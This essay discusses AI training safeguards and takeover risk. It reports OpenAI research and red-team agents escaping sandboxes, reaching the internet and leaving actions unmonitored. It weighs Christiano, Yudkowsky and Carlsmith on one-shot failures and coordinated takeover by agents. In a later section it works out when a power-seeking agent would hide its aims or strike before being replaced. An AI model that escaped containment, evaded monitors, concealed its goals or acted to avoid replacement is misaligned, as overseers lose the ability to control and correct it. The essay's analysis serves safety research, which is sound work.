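While OpenAI was deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra, it was also repairing the safeguards around its training. On 20 September a different research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the monitoring system's alert within three minutes. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, so most of that time passed after the review had begun. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

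OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It says it found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to detect.

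In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though people still have to decide to give that instruction. The system addresses the slowest part of the company's response on 20 September.

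### Safety cases

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had recommended that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

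OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the main measures, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. They should also run a live monitor that catches a high proportion of misbehaviour and can pause a run automatically.

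A developer who makes such a case has to forecast how both the agent and the safeguards will behave. The part on alignment training supports an estimate of p. Containment limits L, the possible loss, while monitoring and shutdown determine q. Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case on 19 September for the run that escaped the next day. It might have claimed, wrongly, that the model could not reach the internet and that an alarm would stop the run quickly. It might also have claimed, correctly, that a monitor would detect it if the model did reach the internet.

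Several layers of safeguards can make a disaster very unlikely even if each one is unreliable. If an agent has a 5% chance of trying to escape, the sandbox a 10% chance of failing and monitoring a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three is 0.05%. That figure assumes the three events are independent, but an agent able to defeat a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor, so the true figure could be much higher.

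The guidelines allow for mistaken forecasts. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says the training team must reply to a dissenting report written to find weaknesses in the argument. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on that case. This makes the approval easier to correct, much as Collingridge advised.

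OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have governed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, however, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how capable models may become. To go beyond the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on how well people can monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

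### What waiting gains and loses

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra allowed OpenAI to avoid harm it could not have undone. Customers' agents can disclose secrets, make payments and send messages, and switching the model off afterwards would not reverse any of these. OpenAI can still release the model if further work or better evidence justifies it, so a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

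But tests cannot supply all the evidence that use provides. OpenAI discovered the long-horizon model's persistence only when the model was in use, and it based GPT-6 Astra's monitoring for customers partly on its experience with staff. If the company releases only models that pass its tests, it never learns how the rejected ones would have behaved, so forecasts improve more slowly and only for models that already looked safe. While an overly lenient standard eventually leads to incidents, an overly strict one may go unnoticed because nobody sees the benefits that customers missed.

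The developer can also still use a model that it withholds from release. Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face breach and entered the Medicare portal. Withholding a release protects customers, but it may do little for outsiders whose systems the developer's own agents can reach.

A developer can get some of the missing evidence from a trial that blocks irreversible actions. The mail-order firm could let a new agent handle real complaints for a month while a person sends every email and approves every refund. The firm could then count how often the agent's drafts tried to disclose an address or exceed its authority. Because the person would hold back improper emails, the trial would not show how the agent behaves after a customer replies to one.

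## The dispute over failures that cannot be survived

A new AI agent can learn from its bad email drafts with little harm if a person checks each one before it goes out. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how much of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would remain if every decision had stakes that low. His answer is the most precise theoretical case for relying on correction instead of forecasts, but it assumes that no mistake is fatal. Critics expect AI to become capable of mistakes that nobody survives.

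### Low-stakes alignment

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose the mail-order firm's agent answers complaints, and a bad answer costs the firm at most £10. Customers start complaining about a type of lamp the agent has never dealt with, and it answers badly. Staff mark the answers, the developer retrains the agent overnight, and it does better the next day. Nobody had to predict how the agent would handle the new lamp, but the owner did have to predict that no answer could cost more than £10 and that retraining would take only a day.

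The formal definition compares the system with an aligned one over T decisions. Christiano writes U for the expected value of everything that follows if the system gives a particular output now and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. The largest difference that a single output can make to U is ρ (rho). The delay k is the number of decisions before the system can learn from its latest data. He wants the system's total value to fall short of the aligned system's by no more than a constant multiple of

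ρ × k × √T

The product ρ × k is the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. The square root reflects learning, because if the average error after t decisions is proportional to 1/√t, the total error over T decisions is roughly proportional to √T, which grows more slowly than T.

With ρ at £10, 50 complaints a day and a constant of one, the bound on total loss is £50,000 over 10,000 complaints, or £5 each. Over a million complaints it is £500,000, or 50p each. But if one answer could destroy the firm, which is worth £1 million, the bound would be at least £50 million and the guarantee would be worthless. Christiano therefore says the bound means something only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

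The losses add up because the real system's outputs can replace an aligned system's one at a time, in order, with the aligned system still producing everything afterwards. Each replacement causes some loss, and after T replacements every output is the real system's, so its total shortfall is the sum of the T losses. Standard training methods can keep this sum within the bound if the error is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The errors of neural networks are not convex, so Christiano cannot prove the result for them. He expects something similar to hold, partly because any difficulty in training would also hold back the aligned system used for comparison.

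The argument assumes that somebody can score each output correctly. The remaining problem is to find a training signal that does this, and retraining cannot solve it. For instance, more training on the user ratings that had encouraged GPT-4o's flattery might have made the model worse. Nobody can calculate U exactly either, since the merits of some decisions become clear only years later. Christiano thinks a good signal probably requires people to find out what information the model has.

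He also assumes that no AI system can quickly seize resources from people or corrupt its own training. Seizing resources would make ρ enormous. Corrupting its training would in effect make k unlimited, because new data would no longer improve the system's behaviour.

Christiano does not claim that the world meets these conditions. He divides alignment roughly into two problems, low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes, and started with the first because he could define it precisely. Solving the first would be real progress, but catastrophes would still need a separate solution.

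### The argument from a single try

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that the catastrophes make alignment unlike ordinary engineering. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. His argument has five main premises:

1. Developers who continue on their present course will at some point run AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
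2. If it did, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
3. Everything people learn beforehand must therefore come from AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
4. The move from weaker AI to superintelligence will change conditions more than a launch changes them for a space probe, and developers understand AI much less well than engineers understand probes.
5. When conditions change this much, a first attempt is likely to fail even if careful people make it.

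He concludes that nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and knowledge. Premises 1 and 2 show only that people would get a single try. This is a more extreme version of Wiener's warning about machines that finish before anyone can intervene. The conclusion that the try would probably fail depends on the other three premises.

Yudkowsky supports the fifth premise with examples of engineering disasters. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer, launched in 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of weightlessness.

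His other space example is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers designed to accept software updates from Earth so they could fix some mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one that would have fixed the antenna. The lander was still harder to repair than a car on Earth, because a mistake could disable the update system too. PocketOS faced the same danger when one request appeared to delete both its database and its backups.

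Yudkowsky chose these examples because they were failures, so they show that careful people can fail but not how often. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it failed. His third example is France's defeat in 1940, after German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which the French had expected to slow them down. Germany could also try its invasion only once, and it succeeded.

In a comment on the essay, a former aerospace engineer says that about half of the CubeSats (very small satellites) launched up to around 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%, which the engineer attributes largely to companies launching many copies of one design and to teams buying parts that had already flown. This supports Yudkowsky's view that novelty is dangerous, and also suggests that teams can reduce novelty by reusing what has already worked.

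In the model from the first section, r is zero for a failure that nobody survives, because nobody would be left to undo any of the loss. Suppose a job is worth 10 and the loss would be 10 billion. The tolerable failure rate is then one in a billion, and an owner would need about three billion runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent met it. Monitoring can raise the tolerable rate only by stopping the attempt before it succeeds.

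### Which decisive advantages can people prevent?

Having only one try is not necessarily alarming. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that a person who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second try if it contains a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. A decision about an AI system might also frighten people but turn out to be safe whatever they choose, for example because ordinary training never produced the dangerous motive they feared.

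Carlsmith therefore asks when people start relying on an AI system's motives because they could no longer stop it. He thinks this happens when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Can people avoid it? |
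|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other agents | Yes in principle, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | Several agents, able to coordinate, try together | Harder, though people could prevent or delay it by limiting coordination and relying less on AI to restrain AI |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because blocking coordination is not enough |
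| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever gaining a unilateral advantage. But it might be impossible to restrain one powerful agent without using others. A firm might need one AI system to defend its computers against an AI hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose work nobody understands. As people rely more on such agents, the agents collectively gain power. Carlsmith suggests that people could get some of the protection from AI systems that are not agents, from ordinary technology whose properties they can verify, or from defences that are much easier to build than to break. But if development does not slow, he expects that some group of agents will eventually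 be able to take over by working together.

Keeping agents from communicating might delay this. But developers can be wrong about whether agents are able to coordinate, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face attack.

Agents might also act at the same time without communicating. A war or natural disaster could simultaneously give many of them a better chance of gaining power. If one agent openly rebelled, others might join to share the gains, or because they expected people to restrict them next.

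Dividing power among agents also requires a way to count them. Carlsmith tends to treat copies of a model as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. By that definition, a developer that assigned a thousand copies to watch one another might have given a single agent control of both the work and the supervision. If each copy cared only about its own success, the copies would be separate agents, and one might have reason to report another. The developer would need to forecast whether the copies would work towards the same outcome or only their own success.

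Yudkowsky doubts that a balance among superintelligences would protect people. He expects them to negotiate an arrangement that suits them all and leaves humans out. He adds that if a plan to balance them failed, nobody could try another. That second point is sound, but it does not show how likely the plan is to fail. Yudkowsky compares such plans to an aeroplane's wings, which lift the plane without removing its weight. Aeroplanes do fly, but their designers could learn from crashes and try again.

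People may not notice when an advantage becomes decisive. Carlsmith expects no sharp threshold, and thinks each new system may just have a better chance of success than the last. According to an essay published by OpenAI, it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable AI is as it surpasses people in more respects. A developer might therefore run a system for months after people had lost the ability to stop it, still assuming that they could.

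### How much do smaller failures teach?

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks people can learn a great deal that way.

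Yudkowsky replies in his 2026 essay that he never meant people would learn nothing. NASA had learned from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons, but NASA had not learned enough to prevent the failure. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks calls the remaining disagreement quantitative. He thinks work with weaker AI can substantially change the chance of catastrophe at each new level of capability. How much it changes depends on the time available, how well people use that time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

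Christiano expects the resemblance to be close because developers can keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase. They never have to apply a method that worked on a weak system, unchanged, to a vastly stronger one. He argues that before any AI can overpower humanity, slightly weaker systems will already have done impressive work, including alignment research. Researchers can also study in advance how a model might behave well only to deceive them.

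Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get a difficult technology right the first time, as with the Moon landing, generally by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He regards the claim that nobody can do this with AI as a central part of the worry, and as separate from the claim that people get only one try.

Yudkowsky has a specific reason to doubt that such practice will be similar enough. Someone who handles ten dollars honestly might still steal a billion, because they can tell when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI that can tell it is too weak to overpower humanity has no reason to try. People can test it safely only because it lacks the power to act on dangerous motives, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it would do with that power.

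A comment on the essay, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, develops this objection. Engineers can test a rocket with a dummy that weighs about as much as an astronaut, because the rocket behaves the same way with either aboard. A capable AI, however, might recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Developers also tend to make several changes between models, so a new model may combine changes that nobody has tested together. Even an AI that behaved sincerely in every test might later change its aims if copies of it ran a whole research programme and met new ideas every day.

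Kokotajlo separates how new an attempt is from how critical it is, and thinks people can reduce both. Realistic tests that the AI cannot distinguish from real use would make deployment less new. Monitoring, several layers of protection and rewards for cooperative AI would make a failure less likely to be catastrophic. This extends the case for monitoring and reversibility to the most extreme failures, but people would have to put the safeguards in place before the attempt and predict that they would hold.

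He doubts that present companies will do enough, partly because of competition. He also expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI may help to build the next. If each of two independent tries had a one-third chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

The danger would keep growing unless each try was much safer than the last. With a constant 1% risk per try, the chance of surviving 100 tries would be 37%. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, the chance of surviving any number of tries would stay above 80%. Kokotajlo estimates an 80% to 90% chance of failure if companies continue racing. This is a judgement, and he says he has no good way to calculate it.

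OpenAI's recent models give both sides some support. The long-horizon model's persistence reappeared in GPT-6.1 Astra, so an early failure did resemble a later one. But OpenAI's repairs in July did not stop its agents from finding another way onto the internet, so learning from one failure did not always prevent the next. GPT-6 Astra was also more aware of being tested, and that kind of change makes practice less informative.

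Christiano foresaw part of this difficulty. Developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so the need for working products will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the most important questions. He rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism about experiments but does not think they can replace prediction altogether.

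### Would a capable agent wait?

An early attempt to seize power would probably fail, and people could learn from it. Carlsmith mentions this possibility when he lists the lessons of survivable failures. Anthropic's Bumpers plan likewise relies on catching a misaligned model in time to rewind its training. But a well-informed agent that wanted power would try to avoid a failure people could learn from, and might behave well until nobody could stop it.

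Christiano thinks training makes part of this strategy difficult, because developers reward models for impressive work and so select against models that hide their abilities. By the time an AI could design a dangerous technology, he expects others to have done something almost as impressive in public view. This is a good reason to expect warnings about what AI can do, but a weaker one to expect warnings about what it wants, because a model could work as well as possible and hide only its aims. Christiano accepts that, beyond some level of ability, models with many different motives would perform well in training to keep their influence.

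Waiting has risks for the agent too, because its developers may replace it. Suppose an agent cares only about seizing power, and has a 20% chance of success now and a 90% chance in a year. If a model with different aims has a 50% chance of replacing it first, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 80%, waiting gives it only an 18% chance, so it should act now. Frequent replacement might therefore provoke attempts while people can still defeat them. But if the agent expected its successor to share its aims, it would have little reason to hurry.

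The agent might also misjudge its chances, because its attempt would be a first try under untested conditions, with the same difficulties that Yudkowsky describes for humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were wrong about how they would be scored. But such errors help only if people recognise the attempt and act on it, and OpenAI's staff let the June evaluation continue after seeing its agents misbehave.

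The same problem arises with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in them, because they might reveal a dangerous aim before the model acts on it and so turn a fatal failure into an ordinary one. Another comment under the essay objects that a company might find such an aim and carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would overtake it. Finding the aim prevents a disaster only if the people who find it are able and willing to stop the work.

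An owner who expects dangerous agents to act early can rely more on monitoring and less on forecasts of their motives. If she expects them to wait, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that they are safe, and she would need to know whether her monitor works against an agent that times its attempt carefully. A monitor that stopped 99% of all attempts would reduce the danger a hundredfold, but one that stopped 99% of clumsy attempts and half of carefully timed ones would only halve the danger from an agent that waits.

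### Losing control in reversible steps

People could lose control even if no agent tried to take it. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards force any large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision could cause a disaster, so the world would be low-stakes by his definition. It could still deteriorate badly if people did not understand what AI was doing in each piece.

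Suppose the mail-order owner gives her agent one more of the firm's 12 functions every few months, starting with complaints and ending with purchasing and accounts. Taking back any one function would cost £10,000, which she could pay from her £60,000 of savings. By the end, taking back all 12 would cost at least £120,000, and probably more, because the staff who knew how to do the work have left. Each step was reversible when she took it, but together they have become irreversible in the sense used in *Revisable by Design*, that correcting them is prohibitively expensive.

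Checking each step separately would not reveal the problem. If the share of decisions that her staff understand falls by 1% a month, an alarm set to detect a monthly fall of 2% will never sound. After five years, the share will have fallen by 45%. OpenAI had a similar problem over a much shorter period, when checks on single actions missed a harmful sequence.

Retraining might not help either, because it corrects only behaviour that the training signal penalises. If people can no longer tell good purchasing decisions from bad ones, they may reward the agent for reports that merely look good. More data and faster retraining would then make the reports more convincing without improving the decisions.

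In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader argues that the most likely danger in the near term is that people start a new process and then cannot or will not stop it. An AI system might gain a decisive advantage only later, because people had already lost control. Competition could cause this loss of control even if no system seeks power. If firms whose agents act without approval grow faster than firms that check each decision, the careful firms may have to drop the checks or close.

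Another reader replies that people can depend on a system without being in danger from it. People in the 1950s might have been alarmed to hear that everyone would one day rely on a telephone assistant for directions, yet nobody now expects Apple's Siri to misdirect all its users at once. This reader trusts studies of existing systems more than reasoning about future ones. The example is a good reason not to treat every delegated task as a loss of control. But Siri's users can still read a map or ask a passer-by, and they soon notice if they arrive at the wrong place.

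The mail-order owner can keep similar alternatives. She can compare the firm each year with how it worked before she had an agent, and have her staff run one function without the agent for a week. She also needs to decide in advance how many functions she could afford to take back at once. If she has £60,000 in savings and taking back each function costs £10,000, she should hand over no more than six, even if the agent has never made a serious mistake.
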